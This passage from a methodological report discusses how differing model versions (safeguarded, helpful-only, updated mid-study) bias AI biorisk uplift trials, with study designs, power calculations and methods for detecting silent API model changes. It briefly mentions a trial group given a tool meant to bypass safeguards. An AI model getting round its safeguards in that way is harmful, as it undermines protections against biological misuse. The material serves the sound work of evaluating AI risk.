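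In this example the expertise gap is zero on the deployed version and −1 on the research version. The difference comes entirely from the scoring scale. A study that gave experts the research version and students the deployed one would find experts ahead by 0.5 points, compared with 1.5 points on a scale without a ceiling. A ceiling can therefore hide some of the bias from a version difference, and may also make experts seem to gain less than they do.

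Ceilings were probably a minor problem in the GPT-4 study, since OpenAI reports that very few people scored 9 or 10 on any task except ideation, the earliest stage. A floor may have been a greater problem, because a participant who missed an early step could learn a lot from the model about later steps without scoring any higher. If this happened more often to students, their uplift would look smaller and the gap between the groups larger.

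Which group seems to benefit more can depend on whether the study measures uplift in points or as a ratio. In the invented example from the first section, students rise from 30 to 45 points with the public product, and professional biologists would rise from 60 to 75. If the professionals use a helpful-only model instead, they reach 85. They then gain more points than the students (25 compared with 15), but their score improves by a smaller factor (1.42 compared with 1.5).

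On a ratio scale, the effects of expertise and version multiply. The professionals' ratio is 0.94 times the students' ratio, which is the product of 0.83, the expertise gap on the public product (1.25 ÷ 1.5), and 1.13, the version effect among professionals (85 ÷ 75). The version difference still favors the professionals, so the observed ratio of 0.94 understates the students' advantage. In points, the same version difference gives professionals an apparent 10-point advantage when the true gap is zero.

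Published studies do not always make the scale clear. Zhang and colleagues say novices were 4.16 times more accurate with LLMs, but that figure is an odds ratio. The odds are the chance of a correct answer divided by the chance of a wrong one. Accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, a difference of about 12 percentage points or a ratio of about 3.5. Two groups can have equal odds ratios but different gains in percentage points, so a reader comparing an expert study with a novice study has to put both on the same scale before considering version differences.

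### The theory of multiple versions of a treatment

Medical researchers met this problem long before AI, since two hospitals may both offer "surgery" but have surgeons of different skill. Causal inference, the statistical study of cause and effect, describes such cases with potential outcomes, the results a person would have under each treatment. Under the consistency assumption, which links potential outcomes to data, the score a participant actually gets with GPT-4 is the score they would get if researchers gave them GPT-4. If "GPT-4" refers to two different versions, one person may have two potential scores with GPT-4. *Extending the sufficient component cause model* describes this problem for treatments in general.

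According to *Toward New Directions in Human Biology*, consistency requires only that any variation in the treatment makes no meaningful difference to its effect, so the versions do not have to be identical. For example, Claude Opus 4 became available halfway through the trial by Zhang and colleagues, but only 11% of participants used it, and the researchers found no significant impact on the results. *Not Just Why, but When and for Whom* (2026) notes that even the time at which a treatment starts can count as a version, which matters for any AI product that changes between sessions.

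The main reference on the subject is VanderWeele and Hernán's *Causal Inference Under Multiple Versions of Treatment* (2013). It gives each version its own potential outcome, just as U(g, v) gives each version its own uplift. VanderWeele and Hernán also point out that the version may matter for one outcome but not for another. In the GPT-4 study, the choice of version may not have affected the time taken, since neither version seemed to save any, but it probably affected completeness.

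VanderWeele and Hernán show that researchers who randomize access to a treatment, but not its version, can still estimate the treatment's overall effect, even without knowing who received which version. The estimate is the effect of the treatment when versions are assigned as they were in that study. For the GPT-4 study, the overall accuracy uplift is about 0.57 points, the average of 0.88 and 0.25. *Formulating causal questions and principled statistical answers* (2019) adds that such a result applies only where the mix of versions is the same.

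Under this theory, the 0.63-point difference is also a valid estimate of how much more these experts would gain than these students if the experts had a model without refusals and the students had the standard one. Some developers now offer less restricted versions to vetted professionals, and a government assessing such a program might want this estimate.

Comparing one version with another requires more. Researchers must know which version each person used, and the people on each version must be comparable after adjustment for measured differences. Random assignment makes them comparable, but it is not the only way. Suppose some experts in a study used the public product because their approval for the research version arrived late. If the delay was unrelated to their skill, researchers could estimate the version effect by comparing them with similar experts who were approved on time. This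 kind of adjustment would not work for the GPT-4 study, because expertise alone determined which version each person used. VanderWeele and Hernán's formula requires the average score of similar people on each version, and no student used the research version.

VanderWeele and Hernán give a medical example that closely resembles the problem in uplift studies. Black and white patients with acute respiratory distress syndrome, a severe lung condition, might receive the same type of ventilation equally often but survive at different rates. The treatment may work differently in the two groups, or one group may receive a worse version of it, such as one with less careful monitoring. VanderWeele and Hernán show how to estimate how well Black patients would have done with the quality of care that white patients received, but the method works only if some comparable Black patients did receive that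 quality of care. The equivalent for GPT-4 would be the students' uplift with the experts' version, which OpenAI has no data to estimate.

The same reasoning applies to comparisons between studies. *A novel approach for identifying and addressing case‐mix heterogeneity*, a paper on combining medical trials, treats each trial's treatment as a separate version, even if the treatments have the same name, because standards of care differ between trials. It separates this variation from differences between patients. Someone comparing one company's trial of experts with another company's trial of students has to account for differences in both the treatment and the participants.

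When no one can estimate the version effect, researchers can still consider how large it might be. *Sensitivity Analysis of the Consistency Assumption* (Knaeble, Lin and colleagues, 2025) presents a formal method for treatments with hidden versions. It represents the bias from versions by a number K, chooses plausible values for K from knowledge of the subject, and subtracts K from the estimated effect. This bias can remain even in a large randomized trial. K measures bias in a comparison of treated with untreated people rather than experts with students, but the table of tipping points uses the same kind of subtraction. If specialists judged that the research version added between 0.1 and 0.5 points for experts, the expertise gap on the standard GPT-4 would be between 0.13 and 0.53, before allowing for chance. If they were confident only that it added something, they could conclude only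 that the gap was smaller than 0.63.

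## Choosing versions and assigning them to participants

The plausible range of 0.1 to 0.5 points for the version effect was only an illustration, because no expert in OpenAI's study used the standard GPT-4. Researchers who plan ahead can measure the version effect or avoid it. They should first decide what question the study will answer, then choose the version needed to answer it, and then decide who gets which version. OpenAI partly reversed this order by starting from the version that each group could use safely and well.

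### From the question to the version

Researchers need a research version to study what people could do with stolen weights, and the deployed version to study what customers can do. One researcher told Paskov and colleagues that people often confuse how well people can use AI for a task today with how well they would do a few years after a model's release, once they have had more practice. The second question usually matters more for safety, and answering it requires well-trained participants and a version that puts few obstacles in their way. The GPT-4 study came closer to answering the second question for experts, who met few refusals, and closer to answering the first for students.

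Writing down the exact subtraction before recruiting anyone, for example "expert uplift minus student uplift, in points, both with the deployed version", lets researchers check that the plan will produce all four averages. Adding a version later is expensive. Another researcher whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed said that reviewers ask why a study did not try some other model, as if the study were an automated test that anyone could rerun, when the team would have to recruit new participants.

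### One version for everyone

The simplest design gives every participant in a treatment arm the same version. It has four cells: experts and non-experts, each with and without the model. OpenAI could have run it with the same 100 people by giving the standard GPT-4 to both treatment arms. The difference between the two uplifts would have estimated the expertise gap on that version. But one of OpenAI's main aims was to learn what GPT-4 could do for experts without refusals, and this design would have told it less about that.

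This design can also fail if the deployed version refuses most of the task. Neither group would then gain much, and an expertise gap near zero would mostly reflect the filters. A research version avoids that problem, but the developer may not want non-experts to have it.

OpenAI's other reason for splitting the versions was that few experts had much practice with chatbots. Researchers can handle unequal skill without changing the model. Those interviewed by Paskov and colleagues suggested measuring people's AI skills at recruitment, training them before the task, and stratifying, which means sorting people by AI experience before randomizing so that each arm gets a similar mix. Stratifying makes the arms within each group comparable, but it doesn't remove the difference in practice between experts and students. Researchers have to address that difference through training or by adjusting for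 measured skill in the analysis.

### Both versions for both groups

A full design crosses the two levels of expertise with three conditions: no model, the deployed version and the research version. OpenAI's later GPT-4o study had this structure. The six cells give the expertise gap on each version and the version effect in each group. They also show whether the version effect is larger for one group than for the other:

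[U(expert, research) − U(expert, deployed)] − [U(student, research) − U(student, deployed)]

In the earlier example with two invented uplifts, this is 0.40 − 0.70 = −0.30, so the research version helps students more than experts.

The main drawbacks of this design are the number of participants it needs and the security risk of giving non-experts the research version. If OpenAI had spread its 100 participants over six cells, each cell would have had only 16 or 17 people.

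Random assignment isolates the effect of the version only if nothing else differs between arms, so all arms within a group need the same training, time limit, interface and dates. Participants should not choose their own version, because those who pick the more permissive one may be more skilled or persistent.

### A bridging arm

A bridging arm is an extra group of participants who are of a type already in the study but use the other model version. For the GPT-4 study, the obvious choice is a third group of experts who use the standard version. OpenAI would have randomly assigned experts to the internet alone, the standard GPT-4 or the research version, and students to the internet alone or the standard GPT-4.

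This five-cell design estimates the expertise gap on the standard version and the version effect among experts. It does not estimate how much students would have gained from the research version, unless the researchers assume that the version effect is the same in both groups. If the bridging arm instead gave students the research version, the design would estimate the expertise gap on that version and the version effect among students.

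Researchers who only want to measure the expertise gap on the deployed version don't need an arm of experts using the research version, because it contributes nothing to that estimate. A bridging arm is most useful when researchers also want to know what experts can do without refusals, as OpenAI did.

Researchers should recruit participants for the bridging arm at the same time as those for the other arms, and randomize them all together. Experts recruited six months later may differ from the first group, and search engines may have added AI features in the meantime. A team that adds the arm late should therefore recruit new experts for the control condition too.

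A developer might also get something like a bridging arm from its normal releases. A researcher interviewed by Paskov and colleagues pointed out that companies often release products in phases anyway. If a company opened a less restricted version to vetted biologists in batches, in an order set by server capacity or lottery, researchers could compare those who had it with those still waiting. The comparison would fail if the company admitted its most experienced users first.

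### A crossover

In a crossover design, each participant uses both versions, on different tasks. A randomly chosen half start with the deployed version, and the rest start with the research version. The analysis compares each person's scores with one version to their scores with the other, so stable differences in ability between people don't affect the comparison. The study therefore needs far fewer people than one that gives each participant a single version.

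The weakness of this design is that people learn between sessions. Ordinary practice causes little bias, since it raises scores for the research version in one half of the sample and for the deployed version in the other. But the estimate is biased when people learn more from one version than from the other. Suppose the true version effect is 0.5 points, but people who start with the research version learn methods that add 0.4 points to their later score with the deployed version. The measured effect will be only 0.1 in that group and 0.5 in the group that starts with the deployed version, for an average of 0.3. Researchers can check for this by analyzing the first session alone, but they then lose the advantage of needing fewer participants.

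*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* describes a different kind of crossover, which Amazon used to study planning for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) attacks. One group of non-experts wrote a plan without a model, then revised it with one in a second session. Two other groups only wrote a plan, one without the model and the other with it. Amazon could therefore estimate both how much the model helped people create a plan and how much it helped them improve one. In at least one of the four domains, the two estimates were statistically significant in opposite directions.

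No group in the Amazon study revised a plan without the model, so the estimate for revisions includes whatever people would have gained from four more hours of work. A crossover between model versions avoids this problem if it uses both orders. A crossover between no model and a model can't easily use both orders on a single plan, because participants who start with the model can't forget what they learned from it.

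### How many participants each design needs

The calculations below assume that scores within each cell have a standard deviation of 2 points on a 10-point scale, which is more cautious than the 1.5 points assumed earlier. Researchers should replace the 2-point figure with one from a pilot or a similar study. OpenAI, for example, planned to use its GPT-4 data to choose the size of its next study.

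With a standard deviation of σ and n people in each cell, the difference between two uplifts has a standard error of 2σ/√n. With σ = 2 and 25 people per cell, the standard error is 0.8 points, which is larger than the 0.63-point difference in the GPT-4 study. Even if every participant had used the same version, a study of that size would have had about a 12% chance of detecting a true expertise gap of 0.63 points. It could reliably detect only gaps of about 2.2 points or more.

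The usual target is 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the effect if it is real, with a two-sided test at the 5% level. To detect a difference of δ between two uplifts, the number of people per cell is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 4σ² / δ²

The 1.96 corresponds to the 5% significance level and the 0.84 to 80% power. Detecting a gap of 0.63 points takes about 316 people per cell, or more than 1,260 across four cells. With a standard deviation of 1.5, it would still take about 178 per cell.

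A version effect within one group is easier to detect. Both uplifts use the same control arm, so the control average cancels out, and the version effect is the average score with the research version minus the average score with the deployed version. With two averages instead of four, the 4 in the formula becomes a 2, and detecting a version effect of 0.5 points takes about 251 people per arm.

| Design | Cells | What it estimates | Participants needed |
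|---|---|---|---|
| One version for everyone | 4 | Expertise gap on that version | About 1,270 for a gap of 0.63 |
| Bridging arm of experts | 5 | Expertise gap on the deployed version, and version effect among experts | About 1,580 for a gap of 0.63 |
| Full design | 6 | Both expertise gaps and both version effects | About 1,900 for a gap of 0.63 |
| Two versions within one group | 2 | Version effect in that group | About 500 for an effect of 0.5 |
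| Crossover within one group | 2 orders | Version effect in that group | About 126 for an effect of 0.5 |

The crossover figure assumes that each person's two scores correlate at 0.5 and that learning does not distort the result. A stronger correlation would reduce the figure further.

Kelly and colleagues recommend a stricter significance level of 0.005 for new causal claims. This raises the required sample from 316 to about 537 people per cell, and from 251 to about 426 per arm. The stricter level makes sense for a published claim about how experts and novices differ, but it fits a tripwire study less well because it makes a real effect easier to miss.

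Few developers could recruit 500 biologists with doctorates, let alone 1,900 participants of both kinds. But larger effects require fewer participants, because the required number falls with the square of the effect. Detecting a version effect of 1 point takes about 63 people per arm, and detecting one of 2 points takes about 16. A small bridging arm could detect a very large version effect, such as that of a filter that blocks nearly all biology questions, but it would probably miss the 0.19 points suggested by the earlier rough estimate of refusals in the GPT-4 study.

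Researchers can also reduce noise by giving everyone a short test beforehand and adjusting for the scores. If those scores have a correlation of 0.6 with scores on the main task, the adjustment cuts the required sample by 36%, from 316 per cell to about 202. Averaging each person's score over several tasks also helps.

### Anthropic's trials with more than one version

Anthropic ran an early trial with both a standard model and one without safeguards. According to the *Claude 3 Model Card*, people using Claude 3 without safeguards answered harmful biological questions slightly more accurately, and in less time, than people with only internet search. Accuracy and time did not change for the group whose model had safeguards.

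If the three groups were otherwise alike, this suggests that removing the safeguards made Claude 3 somewhat more useful. The evidence is weak, however, because Anthropic gives no figures for the uplift in the card and reports no direct test of one version against the other. A small gain in one group and none in the other could easily arise by chance. The card also omits the number of participants, their expertise and how Anthropic assigned them to groups.

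A comparison table in the Amazon paper lists the trial as having 30 experts in three arms. The model card supports the three arms but not the 30 experts. An all-expert sample would have been an odd choice, because Anthropic's warning threshold at the time was for "sub-expert-level individuals" to become more than 25% more accurate than with Google alone. The table cites a separate Anthropic report on Claude 3 Opus, which may be the source of the number. But the paper is not a reliable guide to this trial, since its main text describes Anthropic's assessments as having no control groups. Until someone confirms that the participants were experts, readers should not treat the Claude 3 result as evidence about experts. If there were 30 participants, each arm had about ten, too few to detect a small effect of model version.

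Anthropic reported a clearer result in its *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025). It divided 24 people with science or engineering backgrounds but no biology experience into three groups of eight. One group had only internet search, one had a helpful-only model, and one had a model with safeguards plus a tool meant to bypass them. Each participant wrote a plan for a dangerous biological task, and biosecurity specialists graded the plans. The helpful-only group scored significantly higher than the other two groups, whose scores were similar.

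With eight people per group, only a large difference could have reached statistical significance. Anthropic does not say whether it assigned people at random, and it gave the group with safeguards three days instead of two because of technical problems. The extra day should have helped that group, which if anything makes the result more convincing. But the trial compared a helpful-only model with a safeguarded model plus a workaround, so the difference does not estimate the version effect for ordinary customers, who don't have the tool.

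Anthropic's small planning trial, mentioned in the first section, compared each of two models with the same control group. *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) reports that participants with Claude 4 models, especially Claude Opus 4, planned much better than those with only the internet. The Amazon paper gives the uplift ratios as 2.53 for Opus 4 and 1.70 for the smaller Claude Sonnet 4. This design lets developers measure how much more uplift a stronger model provides, but the trial couldn't measure how much safeguards reduce uplift, because participants used Claude with its safeguards removed.

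### When a developer will not give non-experts the research version

A full design, or a single research version for everyone, requires non-experts to use a model that answers dangerous questions. Developers have good reasons to refuse this. A study that finds a large uplift among novices has also given that uplift to the novices who took part. OpenAI was worried about this and noted that every run of the study creates a new group of people who know more about biological threats, and that other developers' studies add to the total. It kept its sample small partly for this reason, which conflicts with the sample sizes above.

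But expertise is an imperfect way to decide who can safely be given the model. Experts may learn less from it, but they are better able to act on what they learn. OpenAI's technical precautions, including isolated servers and encrypted access that was available only during the experiment, would have worked equally well with students. Some of the risk also comes from the tasks, because even participants without a model could learn dangerous things. OpenAI found that detailed instructions were easier to find online than it had expected.

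One reply is therefore to vet and supervise non-experts as strictly as experts. Anthropic gave the helpful-only group among its 24 novices a model without safeguards. Active Site, which ran the laboratory trial with 153 novices, let them use models with some filters off. Anthropic says that trusted people sometimes need a model without safeguards so that testers can learn the limits of its abilities. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic recruited participants for its Claude 4 planning trial through the outside companies Sepal AI and Mercor.

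Vetting makes the sample less typical. OpenAI accepted only US citizens and permanent residents who passed a background check, and people willing to be checked may be unusually careful or well educated. The comparison with experts remains fair if both groups have the same checks and supervision. Sample size is a bigger problem, because a developer might let eight supervised novices use a helpful-only model but is unlikely to let 316 do so.

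Giving some experts the deployed version is easier to defend, because nobody gains access to anything new. It also doesn't have to increase the number of participants. If OpenAI had divided its 50 experts into three arms of about 17, the standard error of the expertise gap on the standard GPT-4 would have been about 0.89 points, compared with 0.8 if it had given that version to everyone. The standard error of the research version's added benefit for experts would also have risen, from 0.57 to 0.69. For a study as small as OpenAI's, removing the version confound would have been worth the loss of precision. This design still would not have shown how much students could gain from a model without refusals.

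Researchers can also replace the dangerous tasks with harmless proxy tasks that need similar skills, such as growing a safe bacterium. If the deployed version seldom refuses the proxy tasks, both groups can use it, and the security objection mostly disappears. Researchers should test how often it refuses them first, since Fable 5's filters at launch would have blocked many harmless biology questions. Proxy tasks can't show how much refusals reduce uplift on dangerous tasks, because they are chosen to avoid refusals.

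The proxy must also be difficult enough. In 2024, Anthropic ran a laboratory pilot with eight people and fairly basic biology protocols. It found no evidence of uplift, but everyone did surprisingly well, including those with only the internet, so the model had little room to help. A few trial sessions without AI before the main study would reveal this problem. Even with well-chosen tasks, researchers have to argue that an expertise gap on harmless work would also appear on dangerous work.

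The remaining option is to drop the comparison between experts and non-experts. Amazon did this in its CBRN study, which recruited 527 non-experts and used specialists only as graders. Its stronger argument was that most developers' safety thresholds concern whether a model enables people who could not otherwise pose a threat, which results from experts do little to show. Amazon also argued that experts could already plan an attack without AI, so including them would inflate the measured uplift. That is not a good argument when there is a control arm, because subtracting the scores of experts who worked without the model removes the ability they already had.

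For thresholds that do concern specialists, such as Anthropic's CB-2, a developer can run a separate study in which experts use the research version. Because the two studies would address different questions, they could use different versions, as long as nobody subtracted one uplift from the other.

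## Holding the version fixed and noticing when it changes

The designs in the previous section assume that the last participant gets the same model version as the first, which researchers can't take for granted in a study that runs for weeks. Paskov and colleagues interviewed 16 researchers in July and August 2025, sorted the problems into nine challenges, and classed only one, intervention fidelity, as native to language models. Drug companies do not normally reformulate a drug halfway through a trial, but an AI company may change a model's weights, system prompt, filters or tools at any time without telling the researchers studying it.

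The researcher who met more refusals from "the same exact model" was fortunate that the team was still planning its experiment. The researcher said that a team that missed such an update during a three-month study would be comparing "apples and oranges". Only one of the 16 researchers worked at an AI company, so the interviews mostly reflect the experience of outsiders, who know the least about updates.

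A model version can change even when the weights stay the same. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes three incidents in 2025 in which the Grok chatbot ran on the social network X with an altered system prompt. Grok's developer, xAI, blamed two on rogue employees and the third on a faulty update. Anyone who took part in a study through X during one of these incidents would have used a different model version from someone who took part a week earlier.

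### When an update biases the comparison

Paskov and colleagues distinguish changes that reach all participants equally from changes that do not. This distinction can be hard to apply, because an update released to every user at once can still affect experts and students unequally if the two groups do their sessions at different times.

Suppose a model update on August 7 raises every participant's uplift by 0.5 points. If 20% of the experts' sessions and 80% of the students' sessions come after the update, it adds 0.1 points to the experts' average uplift and 0.4 to the students'. Students will appear to gain 0.3 points more than experts even if both groups benefit equally from each version. In general, the bias is the version effect multiplied by the difference between the two groups' shares of sessions on the new version. OpenAI's GPT-4 study was the extreme case, because one share was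 100% and the other was zero.

This could easily happen by accident, because experts are harder to recruit and may start later. Researchers can prevent it by booking experts and students in the same proportion every week. They should do the same for the treatment and control arms, since search engines change too.

Even with perfectly matched schedules, the expertise gap may differ before and after an update. The study will then measure an average of the two gaps, which is a fair result for the period but does not describe either version.

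The model is less likely to change during a shorter study. Chauvin and colleagues monitored 189 endpoints and found 37 suspected changes, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. An endpoint is one model served by one company through an application programming interface (API), which software uses to send requests to the model. As a rough estimate, an eight-week study of one endpoint would have about a 12% chance of at least one change at that rate. The rate varied widely between companies, from 2.2 a year at Fireworks to none at OpenAI, where the researchers followed 19 endpoints. The rate also leaves out most of what can change in a chatbot, such as its tools.

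### Two trials in which the models changed

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* reports a laboratory trial in which Active Site let the available models change. Active Site randomly assigned 153 novices to an arm with LLMs (77 people) or an arm with only the internet (76). They worked on five laboratory tasks over 39 four-hour sessions between June 26 and August 22, 2025. The LLM arm could use any model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI, with the companies' safety classifiers off. Active Site added GPT-5 on August 7 and Claude Opus 4.1 on August 18, so the LLM arm had GPT-5 for the last 12 sessions and Opus 4.1 for the last five.

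Four people in the LLM arm (5.2%) completed the core sequence of three tasks, compared with five in the internet arm (6.6%). The new models do not undermine this comparison, because Active Site randomized everyone in a single batch, both arms worked on the same dates, and everyone in the LLM arm got each new model on the same day. The comparison is a valid estimate of how access to three companies' models, as they changed over that summer, affected these novices.

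It is not an estimate for any particular model, because participants moved freely between models. OpenAI's models accounted for 41.7% of the tokens (the pieces of text that a model processes), Google's for 32.6% and Anthropic's for 25.7%. Active Site also could not have measured the effect of GPT-5 by comparing sessions before and after August 7, because by then participants had six weeks of practice, and some tasks had only become available partway through the study. The LLM arm also had only four completions, which left very little to compare.

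The trial had limited power even for its main question. Active Site had planned for completion rates of 18.8% without LLMs and 40.4% with them. Given how few people finished, it calculated afterward that the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completion and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two completion rates was 0.24 to 2.62. The observed rates of 5.2% and 6.6% are therefore not evidence that the models made no difference.

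The dates also show how easily version records can be wrong. According to a chart caption in the paper, participants began using GPT-5 in week 5, but August 7 was in week 7. The error does not affect the main result, but anyone who split the data at week 5 would misclassify about ten sessions. Researchers who later reanalyzed the trial's transcripts (see the next section) could work from the chats themselves.

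Zhang and colleagues, of the data company Scale AI and the biosecurity organization SecureBio, added Claude Opus 4 partway through their study to match real-world conditions. They found no significant impact from the 11% of participants who used it, but the main text of their paper does not describe the test or give its figures.

Such a test probably had little power, because only about six of the 57 participants (11%) tried Opus 4. Comparing them with the other 51 would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 1.2 standard deviations, which is very large, and about a 21% chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation. Ten participants answered many questions each, so an analysis of individual answers could do somewhat better. But the people who tried Opus 4 chose to do so, and they may have been more skilled or more curious than the rest.

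The low uptake of Opus 4 is better evidence than the significance test. If Opus 4 had raised its users' accuracy by 20 percentage points, and those users had answered 11% of the questions, average accuracy would have risen by only 2.2 points. The study's estimated uplift was about 12 points, so most of it would remain. However, the six users were 11% of participants and may not have given 11% of the answers. If they included several of the ten people who did most of the written tasks, Opus 4 could have influenced a much larger share of the data.

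The study's design also gave some protection, because those ten people alternated between working with and without LLMs, which spread both conditions over the whole period. They also always worked next on whichever set of questions had the fewest completed tasks, partly so that a change during the study would not fall mostly on one set. The main finding, that novices did better with a range of mid-2025 models than with the internet alone, is therefore secure against this problem, but a claim about how much Opus 4 contributed would not be.

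### Pinning a version

The first precaution is to choose a dated snapshot, a saved version of the model that the company promises not to change, and to request it by its exact identifier. Many shorter names are aliases, which the company can point to a newer model. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) found that DeepSeek used the name "deepseek-chat" for ten successive releases over nineteen months. All nine AI companies in the sample offered versioned identifiers, but only five documented identifiers that customers could pin, and only two published which snapshots their aliases currently pointed to.

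Chatbot websites are worse for this purpose because none of the seven companies with both an API and a chatbot disclosed which snapshot the chatbot was using at any given time. Unless the chatbot itself is the subject of the study, participants should work through an interface that the researchers build on the API. Zhang and colleagues had such a platform, which connected participants to several models and recorded every request.

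Pinning a snapshot fixes at most the model's weights. The company can still change its filters or how it runs the model, and a different host may add other filters. Abraham and Bucknall note that Microsoft's Azure service applies content filtering to OpenAI's models by default, while OpenAI's own API does not. They also found no company that let outsiders verify that the model answering a request was the one in its published safety evaluation. The model identifier returned with each answer is an unverified claim by the company.

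Researchers who need more certainty can run an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download, on their own computers, or use a host such as Replicate, which identifies each deployment by a code computed from its contents, so a changed deployment gets a different code. Neither option works for a closed model, but researchers can ask its developer to guarantee a fixed version until the study ends, as Paskov and colleagues suggest, and to include the system prompt and filters in the guarantee. Active Site's access to models without safety classifiers suggests that developers will sometimes make special arrangements for a study.

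It also helps to check when the company plans to retire the snapshot. Anthropic withdrew Claude 3 Haiku from its own API on April 20, 2026, while Amazon's Bedrock service listed it until September 10. A team that lost access in April could have moved to Amazon, but that would itself have been a version change, since the two services may use different filters or settings.

Pinning the model doesn't suit a study of the deployed version, since customers get the updates too. Researchers running such a study can instead keep it short, match the groups' schedules and record what changed.

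### Logging each message and planning for new releases

A methods section that names one model can't show whether every participant used it, so researchers need to record which version answered each message. They should do this automatically, because participants may not know the version.

| What to record for each message | What it helps to find |
|---|---|
| Time, participant, arm and task | Whether the groups used the model in the same period |
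| Model identifier requested and identifier returned | An alias that has moved, or a switch to a fallback model |
| System prompt, or a code that changes when its text does | Edits by the research team or the interface provider |
| Temperature, reasoning effort and length limits | Settings that differ between groups |
| Tools available and tools used | A search or code tool that stopped working |
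| Refusals, filter notices and errors | A change in safeguards, or an outage that looks like one |
| Account and access route | Looser or stricter filters for some users |

A team should test the whole system, including data export, before the first session. Active Site could count the images that participants uploaded to OpenAI's and Google's models but not to Claude, because the exported Claude data did not include files. The logs may contain sensitive answers, so the team should decide separately which parts to publish.

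Researchers should also decide before the study how to treat new releases. Active Site defined the treatment as access to three companies' model families, so GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 became part of the treatment when they were released. This makes sense for a study of what novices can do with the best available AI. For a study of the expertise gap, it is usually better to withhold new models, because adding them makes the result harder to interpret, even if both groups get them.

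If the team allows new releases, it should add each one for everyone on the same day. Its analysis plan can specify one estimate from all the data and another from only the sessions before the first new model. The second estimate will be less precise, and in a trial of learning over many weeks it may measure something different, since participants will have had less time to practice. Specifying both in the plan prevents the team from choosing the more interesting one afterward.

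Logs will not show changes that the company makes without changing the identifier. To find these, researchers can send a fixed set of test prompts before the study starts and at regular intervals afterward, for example before each day's sessions. The prompts should go through the same interface, type of account and settings as the participants' messages, with a new conversation for each one. In a biology study, some prompts should be harmless questions close to the subjects that the filters tend to block, because a change in safeguards is most likely to show there. Six of the nine companies in Abraham and Bucknall's sample had terms of service that restricted benchmarking or could discourage it, so researchers should get permission for these tests in advance.

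### Comparing two samples of answers

Language models usually give slightly different answers each time they are given the same prompt, so a changed answer doesn't prove that the model has changed. Researchers need to know whether new answers differ from the original ones by more than the usual variation.

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, treat this as a two-sample problem. An auditor collects many answers to the same prompts on two occasions, or from two services, and measures how similar each answer is to each of the others. In their preferred version, the similarity of two answers to the same prompt is the number of positions at which they have the same token. The test statistic is an estimate of the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which here works out as:

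MMD = average similarity within sample 1 + average similarity within sample 2 − 2 × average similarity between the samples

Suppose two answers from the same sample match at 20 positions on average. If answers from different samples also match at 20 positions, the MMD is 20 + 20 − 40 = 0, and there is no sign of a change. If they match at only 17, the MMD is 6. To find out how often chance would produce a value that large, the auditor shuffles the answers between the two samples many times and recalculates the MMD each time. If 1% of the shuffles give a value at least as large as the original, the p-value is 0.01.

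Gao and colleagues' test had a median power of 77.4% against models they had compressed to run more cheaply or altered to add a hidden watermark, when it used 25 prompts and an average of ten answers to each. They then tested 31 commercial endpoints for Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024 and flagged 11 as different from the weights Meta had published. Each audit cost less than a dollar. The method also works for closed models, because an uplift study can use answers from its first day as the reference.

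A detected change may not matter to participants. When Gao and colleagues compared services on a set of programming problems, the MMD explained only about 39% of the variation in how much the services' accuracy differed. A team that finds a change still has to check whether it affects the kind of help participants need.

*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) found that the test's power stayed below 20% when a provider replaced smaller models with compressed copies. It also warns that differences in the software that runs a model can produce false results. Researchers who want to hold everything fixed would still want to know about a software change, though it may have no practical effect.

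Later methods are mostly designed to detect changes with fewer requests. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) uses only one answer per prompt from the service. The auditor ranks that answer among many from a trusted copy of the model. If the service is running the same model, its answers should be equally likely to fall at any rank. Because the auditor needs a trusted copy, this method is mostly limited to open-weight models.

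*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) instead compares a service with its own earlier behavior and aims to do so with few requests. Its method, B3IT, uses prompts for which the model is almost equally likely to begin with any of two or more tokens, so a small change in the weights can make one clearly more likely. But according to *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026), auditors have to find suitable prompts for each endpoint and may have to find new ones after every change. That paper's system uses one fixed set of ordinary prompts for all models, which is simpler for a team that uses several. The most recent of these papers, *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026), is relevant to researchers who buy access through a relay, a service that passes customers' requests on to a model. It presents a test for such services.

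### Tracking token probabilities

A model picks each token from a list of candidates with different probabilities, and some APIs report the probabilities of the leading candidates. These probabilities contain far more information than the chosen token. If the probability of the most likely token falls from 90% to 80%, the answers may look the same for some time, but the reported probabilities show the change immediately.

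Chauvin and colleagues' method sends a single letter, "x", and asks for one token. The token probabilities vary a little even when the model hasn't changed, partly because the computer processes other users' requests at the same time. The researchers therefore average several readings and use the same kind of shuffling test as Gao and colleagues. In trials on models they had altered, they could detect a single step of additional training. They estimated that hourly checks at GPT-4.1's prices would cost $0.14 a year, compared with $146 for Gao and colleagues' method.

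The method's main limitation is that only 23% of the endpoints reached through OpenRouter, a service that gives access to hundreds of models, reported token probabilities. Access can also disappear. Between 16:00 and 17:00 UTC on September 24, 2025, OpenAI began to require at least 16 tokens of output from GPT-4.1 models on OpenRouter, which blocked the method's one-token requests there but not on OpenAI's own API. A team that relies on this method should have another test ready.

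### Counting refusals

Refusals are cruder evidence than token probabilities, but they bear more directly on uplift. Suppose a model refuses 5% of a set of test questions at the start of a study, and researchers want an 80% chance of noticing if the rate rises to 15%. With a two-sided test at the 5% level, the number of responses they need on each occasion is:

n = [1.96 × √(2 × 0.10 × 0.90) + 0.84 × √(0.05 × 0.95 + 0.15 × 0.85)]² / (0.15 − 0.05)² ≈ 140

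The 0.10 is the average of the two refusal rates. With 140 responses each time, the researchers would expect about 7 refusals at first and 21 later. Detecting a rise from 5% to 10% would take about 435 responses each time, while detecting a rise from 5% to 25% would take about 50.

The responses have to be independent. A filter may treat the same question the same way every time, so asking 14 questions ten times each could provide only 14 useful observations. Asking 140 different questions once each is better. Using the same 140 on both occasions also lets researchers compare the two responses to each question, which usually makes the test more sensitive.

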